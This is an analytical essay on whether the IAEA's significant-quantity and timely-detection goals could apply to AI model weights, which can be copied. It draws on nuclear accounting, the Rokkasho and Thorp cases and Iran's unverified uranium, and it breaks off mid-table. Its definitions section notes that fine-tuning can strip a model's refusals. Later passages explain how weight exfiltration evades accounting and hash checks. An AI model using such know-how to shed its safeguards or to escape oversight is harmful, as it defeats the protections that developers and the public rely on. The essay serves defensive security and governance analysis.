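# Significant quantities and timely detection: can the IAEA's two safeguards goals be applied to AI models that can be copied?

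## How the IAEA defines a bomb's worth of material and a deadline for noticing its loss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments do not turn the material in them into weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. Most are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to open all their nuclear material to inspection. Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. The plant operator measures and records what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, the government reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check the figures. Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspections.

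The IAEA cannot track every gram of nuclear material or have inspectors in every plant every day. Before it plans inspections, it has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must know about the loss. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for treaty members, includes both ideas in its statement of purpose: "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion is the removal of safeguarded material from declared peaceful use.

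The agreement put no figures on "timely" or "significant". According to Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the IAEA asked a standing panel of technical experts to set them. After several years of work, the panel proposed values in 1977 for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The values went into the agency's Safeguards Glossary, and the quantities for uranium are the same today as in the first edition of 1980.

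Proposals for an international AI inspectorate are often based on the IAEA. This raises the question of whether anyone could set equivalents of the IAEA's two numbers, the significant quantity and the deadline for detecting its loss, for AI models, which are files that a thief can copy. Each number rests on several assumptions, so an answer has to start with what the numbers mean for plutonium and uranium.

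### The significant quantity

In the 2022 edition of the glossary the IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as, roughly, the amount of nuclear material from which nobody can rule out the making of a nuclear explosive device. The values in use are these:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
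| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7% of the lighter isotope uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235, and the IAEA draws the line between low and high enrichment at 20%. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors make it from uranium-238. They can also make uranium-233 from thorium.

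The first three rows list what the agency calls direct-use material, which a weapon maker could use in a bomb without enriching it further or changing it into another element in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium and thorium would need one of those processes first.

For uranium, the table counts only the uranium-235, so the total weight of an SQ depends on the enrichment. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. Ordinary reactor fuel is enriched to about 4%, so an SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235 is contained in nearly two tonnes of uranium.

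The IAEA warns against confusing the SQ with a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction in a given shape and surroundings. The SQ also allows for the material that a weapon maker would unavoidably lose in chemical conversion and machining.

The other mistake is more common, and specialists make it too. People describe the SQ as the minimum needed for a bomb, or as about what one bomb takes. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects both descriptions. He points out that the United States Department of Energy uses a planning figure of 4 kg of plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The difference therefore depends at least partly on a judgement about who might be building the weapon, and some critics hold that the IAEA's judgement is much too lenient.

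The SQ is best read as a planning threshold, the size of loss that inspectors must plan to detect. Moore estimates that if the agency halved its figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be difficult because it is chronically short of money.

### Conversion time and the timeliness goals

A thief with 8 kg of plutonium still has to make it into a bomb. Conversion time is the IAEA's term for how long it takes to turn diverted material, in whatever form it left the plant, into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA based its target detection times, called timeliness goals, on its estimates of conversion time and set them out in the 2001 edition of the glossary.

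| Form of the material when diverted | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same as oxides or other pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures, or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

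The rows are ordered by how much work remains before the material can be used in a bomb. Metal needs only casting and machining. An oxide needs a chemical step first; pure compounds fall towards the one-week end of their range, and mixtures and scrap towards the three-week end. The plutonium in irradiated fuel has to be chemically separated, or reprocessed, behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Low-enriched uranium has to go back through an enrichment plant.

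These times look short because the IAEA assumes a very well prepared adversary. It assumes that all the conversion and manufacturing facilities already exist, that technicians have tested the processes, for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute metal, and that the non-nuclear components, such as the explosives and electronics, have been built, assembled and tested. In the 2001 edition, the agency added the assumption that the diversion is part of a planned sequence of steps meant to produce at least one device before anyone finds out. The times therefore cover only the last stretch of a weapons programme. They also exclude transporting the material to the workshop and the final assembly of the device, so a finished bomb would come somewhat later.

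Cochran checked the shortest figure against the shipping dates for the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. He estimates that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had not made enough high-enriched uranium for the weapon before the middle of July 1945. The metal then took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts left for the Pacific on 26 July. That leaves nine days or less for making the final components. The rest of the bomb was ready by then, as the IAEA assumes it would be, so Cochran finds 7 to 10 days reasonable for a state working today. This is a single case, from a laboratory with the resources of the Manhattan Project, but the IAEA assumes an adversary about that well prepared.

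The 2001 edition linked these estimates to inspection. It defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and the IAEA wanted this to "correspond approximately" to conversion time. The goals in the right-hand column put that rule into practice. They applied in full to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear activities. In states where it had, the agency could allow more time for detection.

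The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times and SQ values unchanged but drops the entry for timeliness goals, which had listed them as one month, three months and one year. It mentions the goals only when explaining that the frequency of inspection at larger facilities depends on the "timeliness detection goals for the nuclear material considered".

The IAEA has also redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step in an acquisition path, the series of steps by which a state could get one SQ of weapon-usable metal. The IAEA's example runs from the diversion of declared spent fuel, through secret reprocessing at a declared plant, to conversion into metal at a hidden one. Inspectors had a deadline for noticing that material was missing under the older definition, while the new one lets them detect the scheme at any step, including those well after the removal.

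The change accompanies a broader shift in how the agency works. The IAEA (2022) says the new edition reflects a greater emphasis on the "State as a whole". The older rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria of 1988 to 1995, prescribed the same checks for every plant of a given type, on the premise that any state might be able to convert the material it diverted. For many states, the IAEA now writes an individual plan with its own performance targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. These plans are internal, so outsiders can no longer look up the deadline for a given country, and the three figures of 2001 remain the clearest public statement of what the agency has meant by "timely".

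### How the numbers become an inspection plan

A state could remove an SQ all at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in small amounts that add up to an SQ over an accounting period, which it calls protracted diversion. The two require different kinds of checking, and the agency's inspection goal for a facility has a component for each.

The quantity component covers the whole accounting period, which is a year in most cases, according to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more over that period, quickly or slowly, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. They do this mainly at the annual stocktaking, when the operator closes its accounts and the inspectors verify what is physically there.

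The timeliness component covers the months between yearly stocktakings. A yearly stocktaking alone might reveal an abrupt diversion eleven months late, so inspectors also make interim visits at intervals set by the timeliness goal. A store of separated plutonium would need a check about once a month, and a store of spent fuel about once a quarter.

According to FDD, the IAEA's overall evaluation gives more weight to the quantity component, which bears more on the conclusion that no material has been diverted. If either component is not met, this means only that the inspectors did not or could not do everything needed to reach that conclusion, and is not in itself evidence of diversion.

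The SQ also decides how many containers an inspector opens. The IAEA uses a standard sampling formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the chance the agency will accept of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the target amount. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a diverter must empty four to collect 8 kg. To have a 90% chance of testing at least one of those four, the inspector must test 88 cans. If the SQ were 4 kg, the diverter would need to empty only two cans, and the inspector would have to test 137. If the agency accepted a 50% chance of detection at 8 kg, the inspector would need to test only 32. All three sample sizes are defensible in principle, and the choice among them depends on how large a loss the agency must catch and how sure it wants to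 be of catching it.

### The material balance

Counting cans works where the material stays in cans. In plants that dissolve, mix and press it, inspectors fall back on an equation. They divide the site into accounting areas and for each one compare what the books predict with what the instruments find:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If an area begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If the closing measurement is 97 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, which is exactly one SQ.

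The meaning of that result depends on the plant. In a facility that handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. In a plant that handles loose powder or liquid, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF every time, because scales and assays have errors and some material stays behind in pipes, filters and vessels, where it is hard to measure well.

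The inspectors therefore compare MUF with its uncertainty, the standard deviation that measurement errors alone would produce. The IAEA expects this to be about 0.5% for plants that fabricate plutonium fuel, or roughly 0.6 kg for the 120 kg in the example. A cautious inspector who allowed three standard deviations would attribute anything under about 1.8 kg to measurement error. A discrepancy of 8 kg is far above that limit. It still would not prove theft, since a clerk may have entered a shipment twice, but the 2001 glossary classed any discrepancy of one SQ or more as a possible anomaly, which inspectors had to resolve. In a larger plant, the same 0.5% amounts to much more plutonium.

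### When a warning comes in time

Behind both goals lies a condition that the IAEA's definitions only half express. Noticing a diversion is of use if somebody can still do something about it. A warning is timely, then, when

detection time + response time < conversion time

where response time is what governments need to confirm the finding, agree on a course and act before the weapon parts are finished.

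The 2001 figures appear to leave little margin under this test. In every row of the table, the timeliness goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time, and for metal it is three times as long. A diverter who removes plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts by day ten, three weeks before the next visit. Even in the slower cases, detection at the very end of the permitted time would leave no time for a response. Cochran calls the one-month goal for metal "puzzling". He adds that both the conversion times and the goals are far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could hardly write up a finding for its Board of Governors in that time, let alone get it to the United Nations Security Council.

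That is the worst case, though, and the agency has reasons not to plan for it alone. Few states have every workshop ready and every process rehearsed, as the worst case assumes. Detection can also come well before the deadline. The official objective includes deterrence by the risk of early detection, which can work even if inspectors would not catch every diversion in time. A government that sees a fair chance of exposure halfway through may decide not to begin. The IAEA concedes that nobody can really quantify this effect, and expects only that it grows with the ability to detect. The inequality is therefore a demanding standard, and the safeguards system falls some way short of it.

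Arms treaty negotiators also arrived at this idea. Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, defined "effective verification" of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles for the Senate in 1988. If the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it early enough to respond effectively and deny the violator the benefit. Allan Krass had said much the same three years earlier in a study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. He wrote that after almost forty years of arms control, the only workable standard was an ability to detect militarily significant violations "in time to make an appropriate response".

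Nitze's standard, like the IAEA's objective, requires someone to decide how large a violation matters and how much time a response needs. Krass acknowledged that these decisions are partly political. In the 1960s and 1970s, American doctrine held that small shifts between two enormous arsenals made no difference, so officials asked only for "adequate" verification. The later demand for "effective" verification came with a doctrine that even a marginal lead was valuable. The standard could change without any change in the instruments because the view of how much cheating was too much had changed.

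### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. The final weights are stored in one or more files. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive.

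Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It requires the weights, suitable software and chips with enough memory, but not the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data to change what it does, for example to teach it a specialty or to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of the weights out of a developer's systems. It is the closest equivalent in AI to diversion, but the original file stays where it was, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing.

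Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. Training a model of 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰, or one part in 150,000. Generating each token takes less than a trillion FLOP, so anyone who has the file can run the model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

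## How well the two numbers have worked for nuclear material

The IAEA often falls short of its own targets, so an AI version of the two numbers would only have to match what inspectors achieve in practice with plutonium and uranium.

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which advised on the provisional values of 1977, also suggested how reliable the checks should be. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives the group's figures as a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If inspectors investigate smaller discrepancies, they catch more diversions but also raise more false alarms. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the agency has been too anxious to avoid false alarms. He argues that since the attacks of 11 September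 2001, most people have accepted an occasional false alarm in return for stricter security.

### The dispute over the quantity

In August 1994, after German authorities seized nuclear material apparently smuggled out of Russia, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its SQs for direct-use material about eightfold. Cochran and Paine (1995) set out the case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. The Nagasaki bomb reportedly contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimate that the same design with 3 kg would still yield 1,000 tons, enough to cause severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks. A more skilled designer could get that yield from about 1 kg, and the United States came close to doing so in a 1951 test with 1 to 2 kg.

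Cochran and Paine also object to how the IAEA derives its threshold from the amount of material needed for a bomb. The agency raises the threshold to allow for manufacturing losses. Cochran and Paine would set it well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state can take a little from each of several plants and a weapon maker can recover much of the scrap.

American regulators already used lower figures for some purposes:

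| Threshold | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Energy Department, strictest protection for oxides and solutions (1995) | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| US Energy Department planning figure, as Moore reports it | 4 kg | not given |
| US Energy Department, strictest protection for metal (1995) | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| NRDC proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg |

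The two protection thresholds determine how heavily a site must guard its material, so they are not direct alternatives to the SQ. But they suggest the American government worried about amounts well under 8 kg.

Cochran also found an oddity at the 20% line between low and high enrichment. 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one SQ, but at exactly 20% the same amount would count as three. Further enrichment would turn the one-SQ batch into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which also counts as three.

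Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, answered the NRDC in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly since analysts derived them more than 25 years earlier. Each time it had considered the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspection together, and had found too little reason to change the values. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount, so a diverter who takes 4 kg instead of 8 kg still risks detection.

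The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the IAEA had known for some time that its figures were too high, and that the member states set them. He said lower figures could easily double the agency's spending on inspections, then $68 million a year. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, defended the existing figures on technical grounds. He accepted that expert designers could manage with less, but doubted that terrorists could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His objection carries less weight for IAEA safeguards because they exist to catch governments, some of which have very capable engineers.

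The critics have the better case on the physics, and Kyd more or less conceded this. The figure has stayed at 8 kg mainly because of cost. Moore described the same obstacle three decades later. A lower value means more inspections, so the governments that pay for them quarrel over any change. The SQ therefore partly reflects what the IAEA's members are willing to spend.

### The dispute over time

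Cochran thinks the one-month goal for metal is too long. He also doubts the longer conversion times, because they depend on what else a state owns.

The IAEA allows one to three months for turning irradiated fuel into bomb parts, for example, mainly because someone has to separate the plutonium first. A state that already runs a reprocessing plant under safeguards can skip this step by taking separated plutonium from the plant, which cuts the time to one to three weeks, the IAEA's figure for pure compounds and mixtures. A state without such a plant could build a crude one in secret. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory study cited by Cochran estimated that construction would take four to six months and that the first 10 kg of plutonium would follow about a week after start-up. The IAEA's worst case assumes that the facilities already exist, so it excludes the construction time.

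The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness. By Cochran's figures, making one SQ of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from diverted reactor fuel enriched to 4%, it takes about 900 if the plant leaves much of the uranium-235 in the waste. A small hidden plant that would need a year with natural uranium could therefore finish in two months with the diverted fuel.

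Cochran would set every timeliness goal at the short end of the conversion time. He doubts that even this would leave time for diplomacy, so he also wants to bar states without nuclear weapons from holding an SQ of separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, and from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on any scale. Governments have not agreed to this. If he is right, though, frequent inspection is a poor safeguard for anything that its holder can turn into a weapon within days, and control has to start with limiting who may hold it.

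The agency has not always kept even to its own timetable. Cochran notes that a shortage of money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals called for.

### Measurement error in large plants

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium. Inspectors can't count cans until the end of the process, so they depend on measurements of liquids, powders and waste, and the errors in those measurements grow with the size of the plant.

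Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so the plant handles roughly 800 kg of plutonium a year. The gap between recorded and measured plutonium at such plants is typically 0.5 to 1% of the amount processed, or 4 to 8 kg. A small plant in normal operation therefore has an annual discrepancy of half to one SQ.

The problem is much worse at Rokkasho in Japan, which its builders designed to process 800 tonnes a year. Lyman goes back to a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used a formula that the IAEA itself had adopted for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to reveal:

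E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here A is the plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings, and σ is the measurement uncertainty as a fraction of A. The factor 3.29 comes from the two probabilities. To hold false alarms to 5%, inspectors must disregard any discrepancy smaller than 1.645 standard deviations. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to exceed that limit 95% of the time, for a total of 3.29.

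Assuming a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one stocktaking a year, Miller calculated that Rokkasho could detect a loss of plutonium with the intended 95% probability only if it reached 246 kg, more than 30 SQs. His result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and a standard deviation of about 75 kg. If somebody removed 8 kg (one SQ) over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from the false-alarm rate of 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss with 95% probability, the plant would have to reduce its measurement uncertainty to about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the standard at the time. Lyman found that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for such plants was still 1% in 2001.

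More frequent stocktaking would help, because less plutonium would pass through the plant between counts. Miller showed that weekly counts would reveal the abrupt diversion of one SQ at a large plant. But cleaning out the equipment, measuring the contents and resolving the discrepancies takes about a week, so the plant would have little time to run. Operators have turned instead to near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant runs.

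Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had such a system, and in 2001 its operator and European inspectors described it as fully operational. A pipe there later began to leak into the building beside one of the tanks where staff measured incoming plutonium. About 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs, had leaked by the time the operator found the problem in 2005. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy after eight months, and confirming the leak took another month. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, was supposed to detect the loss of one SQ within a month, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed any sooner. The leak was an accident that nobody was trying to hide, whereas a diverter would try to disguise the loss.

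A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, shows how long it can take to explain a discrepancy after it is found. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck as powder inside the production equipment, but its instruments could measure such deposits only to within about 15%. That left an uncertainty of some 10 kg, more than one SQ, even if all the plutonium was there. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until a Washington pressure group made the discrepancy public. The clean-out and new equipment cost $100 million, and the operator did not bring the MUF below 10 kg until late 1996.

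For a time the IAEA also had a looser target for such plants, based on what the instruments could detect. It had dropped this target by 1991. Some observers saw that as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects it hid how weak the accounting was. The official goal of one SQ remained, and he had found no report on Rokkasho that claimed the agency could meet it there.

Theft from a large plant is still not easy. The agency also relies on seals and cameras, which would record many of the ways of getting plutonium out of a building. Cochran and Paine reply that these devices cannot guarantee detection of a careful plan by the plant's operators. They reprint a *New York Times* article in which a nuclear industry official said in 1994 that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. That may well have been true, but accounts with a 6% chance of registering a missing SQ provide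 little evidence for it.

### Iraq and undeclared material

Both numbers apply to material a state has declared. If the state obtains uranium in secret and enriches it in a plant it never reports, its declared stocks stay intact. Inspectors can then meet the quantity and timeliness goals in full and still miss a weapons programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq, a treaty member, had gone with a secret nuclear programme. As Cochran recounts, governments concluded that the IAEA had to get better at finding hidden activities, and after four years of work an agency committee agreed on the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board of Governors approved in 1997. States that accept the protocol report much more about their nuclear work, including uranium ore and plans for new facilities, and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors had also begun to wipe surfaces inside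 enrichment plants and analyse the dust. Uranium particles are hard to contain, so this greatly improved the chance of catching a declared plant that secretly makes high-enriched uranium.

The IAEA then offered to inspect declared material less often in states with the protocol in force, once it had concluded that they had no undeclared material or activities. The reasoning is that the conversion times assume a diverter already has somewhere to process the material, so confidence that no hidden facility exists justifies a longer deadline. The agency's individual plans for states, which it calls the State-level approach, extend this reasoning. The deadline and the required probability of detection can differ between states, but the values for one SQ have stayed fixed.

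Lyman regards the change as a retreat. The agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol could not ensure that inspectors would find every hidden site. A hidden site needs material, and declared plants are an obvious source. Cochran quotes Miller on one way to obtain it. The operator of a centrifuge plant understates its capacity and, after the inspectors leave, makes extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared uranium. As of 2005, standard procedures could not detect this. Declared plants therefore still need good material accounting even if the search for hidden plants is good, although a good search does make the deadline somewhat less critical.

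### Iran since June 2025

The most serious current test of the goals involves material that the IAEA had already found and measured. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. The stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half SQs. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. This treats one SQ as one bomb, which Moore warns against.

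The uranium was in the form of hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The IAEA estimates that converting a pure compound of high-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes one to three weeks, and it aims to verify such material every month. Its inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that on 30 July the agency wrote to Iran to remind it of the one-month goal and tell it that verification was overdue. By November the agency had reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock. Inspectors normally maintain this with seals, cameras and regular visits, to confirm that the material they measured last time is still there. Once they lose it, they have to find and measure everything again.

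In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The traffic alone proved very little, and Iran refused a request for access. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency has not accused Iran of diversion, but it had warned in January that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had occurred.

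The IAEA knew at once that it had lost access, and within seven weeks it had cited an agreed deadline that Iran had missed. This gave other governments a definite breach to act on. The difficulty was that an inspection deadline is of little use when a state refuses to admit inspectors, and the IAEA cannot force its way in.

*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still could not verify the stock, and that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. No inspector has ever seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the war. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. *West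 presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the agency's only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. By then inspectors had gone seventeen months without checking a stock they aim to verify every month.

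## Why accounting fails when the item can be copied

The IAEA does not know where Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium is, but if inspectors return and find all of it, they will know that none went to a hidden workshop. Inspectors who find a model's weights where they belong learn much less, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place.

### The balance equation for a file

Suppose one store holds 100 kg of plutonium and another holds a single copy of a model's weights. The records for both stores show nothing coming in or going out all year. During that year, a thief removes 8 kg of the plutonium and copies the weights.

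| | Plutonium | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 1 copy |
| Recorded additions and removals | none | none |
| What the thief now has | 8 kg | 1 copy |
| Measured closing stock | 92 kg | 1 copy |
| Material unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |

In the second theft, the thief makes a new copy and takes it away. An accountant who knew about both steps would add one copy, subtract one, and expect to find one at the end of the year. An accountant who knew about neither step would expect the same number, so the closing count cannot reveal the theft.

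Copying a model is closer to undeclared production of nuclear material than to diversion, because it leaves the declared stock intact. Miller's centrifuge operator, who enriches undeclared uranium, does the same. But he needs a hidden supply of uranium, whereas someone copying a file needs only an empty drive.

Counting does not work any better when there are many copies. A developer with a popular model runs it on many groups of servers, each with its own copy, and keeps backups. Suppose the developer starts the year with 500 copies and logs 40 new ones and 35 deletions, so auditors should find 505. A 506th copy would mean that somebody inside the company made one without logging it, which is worth knowing because forgotten copies are easy to steal. But finding exactly 505 would show only that the log is accurate for the machines the auditors searched, and a thief could still have copied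 any of the 505.

The balance equation works for plutonium for three reasons. Outside a reactor, the total amount of plutonium changes only through radioactive decay, which accountants can calculate. Each gram is in only one place at a time, so stealing a gram from the vault removes it from the vault. Inspectors can also measure plutonium without relying on the operator's records.

A file has only the third property, but to a much higher degree than plutonium does. A computer can compare two files bit by bit without error, so the measurement problem that would have hidden a loss of up to 246 kg of plutonium at Rokkasho does not arise. Nuclear accountants can assume that material is conserved, but that assumption fails for weights.

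A developer can make accounting partly workable by encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips that hold the key. A stolen copy is then useless without the key, and inspectors could count the chips. But the key is a short piece of data that a thief can copy, unless the chip is built never to release it. The chip also has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the protection depends on how well the hardware resists tampering.

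### What a hash can prove

Engineers check whether a file has changed by using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. An inspector can therefore record a model's hash on one visit and check it on the next without taking a copy of the weights.

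The inspector has to watch the operator calculate the file's hash, because an operator who had deleted the file could otherwise read out last year's hash from a note. A stricter method is to give the operator a fresh random number and ask for the hash of that number and the file together, which only someone with access to the file can calculate. To check the answer, the inspector needs either a trusted copy of the file or a set of answers calculated on an earlier visit.

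If the file's hash is correct, the operator has the file and nobody has altered it, but other copies may exist. Anyone who opens a container with an IAEA seal has to break the seal, which leaves evidence of access. Reading or copying a file does not change it, so its hash is the same after a theft as before.

An inspector would have to search every storage device in the world to prove that no other copy existed. The inspector could rule out a copy on a single device by filling its entire memory with random data and reading the data back to confirm that no room is left for anything else. But this works only for devices that the owner hands over, and a thief would withhold a device that held a copy.

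A hash can also help identify a stolen copy. If the hash of a file found elsewhere matches the developer's, the two files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch is only weak evidence against theft, because a thief can change one weight slightly, which alters the hash completely but leaves the model's behaviour practically unchanged. Investigators would then have to compare the weights themselves.

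### One copy is enough

A state with 16 kg of plutonium can make roughly twice as many weapons as one with 8 kg, but a second copy of a stolen model adds little, because the thief could have made it himself for the price of a drive. The spare protects him if the police seize the first copy, but it does not let him run the model on a larger scale unless he also has more chips. The harm therefore depends on who has the model and how much computing power they have, so an inspectorate that had to set a significant quantity in copies would set it at one.

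This removes the tolerance built into nuclear inspection. In the earlier example of 200 cans of plutonium, inspectors had to test only 88 because a diverter needed to take four. If one can were enough, they would have to test 180 for the same 90% chance of detection. Even that much testing would not reveal that weights had been copied, because inspectors would be looking for missing material and copying leaves the original in place.

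Police can undo the theft of 8 kg of plutonium by recovering the material, but recovering a stolen drive that holds a model undoes the theft only if they can be sure that the thief made no further copies. The problem is most extreme when a developer releases a model openly. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that governments can then do very little to stop the model's spread, whereas they can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing borders.

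A thief might also take the weights in pieces. In the nuclear case this is called protracted diversion, and an example is taking 200 g of plutonium from each of 40 batches. Each loss may be too small to measure reliably, but together they leave the plant 8 kg short, which a good enough annual balance will reveal. Copying out an 800-gigabyte weight file in 8,000 pieces of 100 megabytes leaves the original intact, so an annual balance would find nothing missing. Only the outgoing traffic adds up, so guards have to monitor it where data leaves the network.

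Pieces of a model file are less useful to a thief than small amounts of plutonium. Any small amounts of plutonium that add up to 8 kg will do, but the thief of a model file needs particular pieces, and a second copy of one piece cannot replace a missing one. Half of a model's layers will not normally work as a model.

It would still be risky to set a fraction of the file below which a theft does not matter. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 800 gigabytes to 200, usually with only a modest loss of quality. A thief with enough chips could also retrain a damaged model to repair small gaps, and several insiders could each steal part of the file.

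The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, does not cover toxin fragments that are less toxic than the whole, according to its *FAQ*. A laboratory that combines fragments into a toxic form has to register if it has more than a set amount. A similar rule for model weights would not cover a fragment until somebody assembled a working model. But a computer can do that in moments, anywhere, so the thief has to be caught while the fragments are being taken.

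### Amounts in chemical and biological law

The rules for chemical and biological weapons cover some substances whose quantity stays fixed once they are made and others that can grow. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans a class of weapons but lets industry use many of the same chemicals, sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and their peaceful uses. The United States regulates dangerous pathogens and toxins under a separate list, *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

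| Substance | Amount in the rule | What the amount means |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin | 1 tonne | The most a country may hold in total, for permitted purposes |
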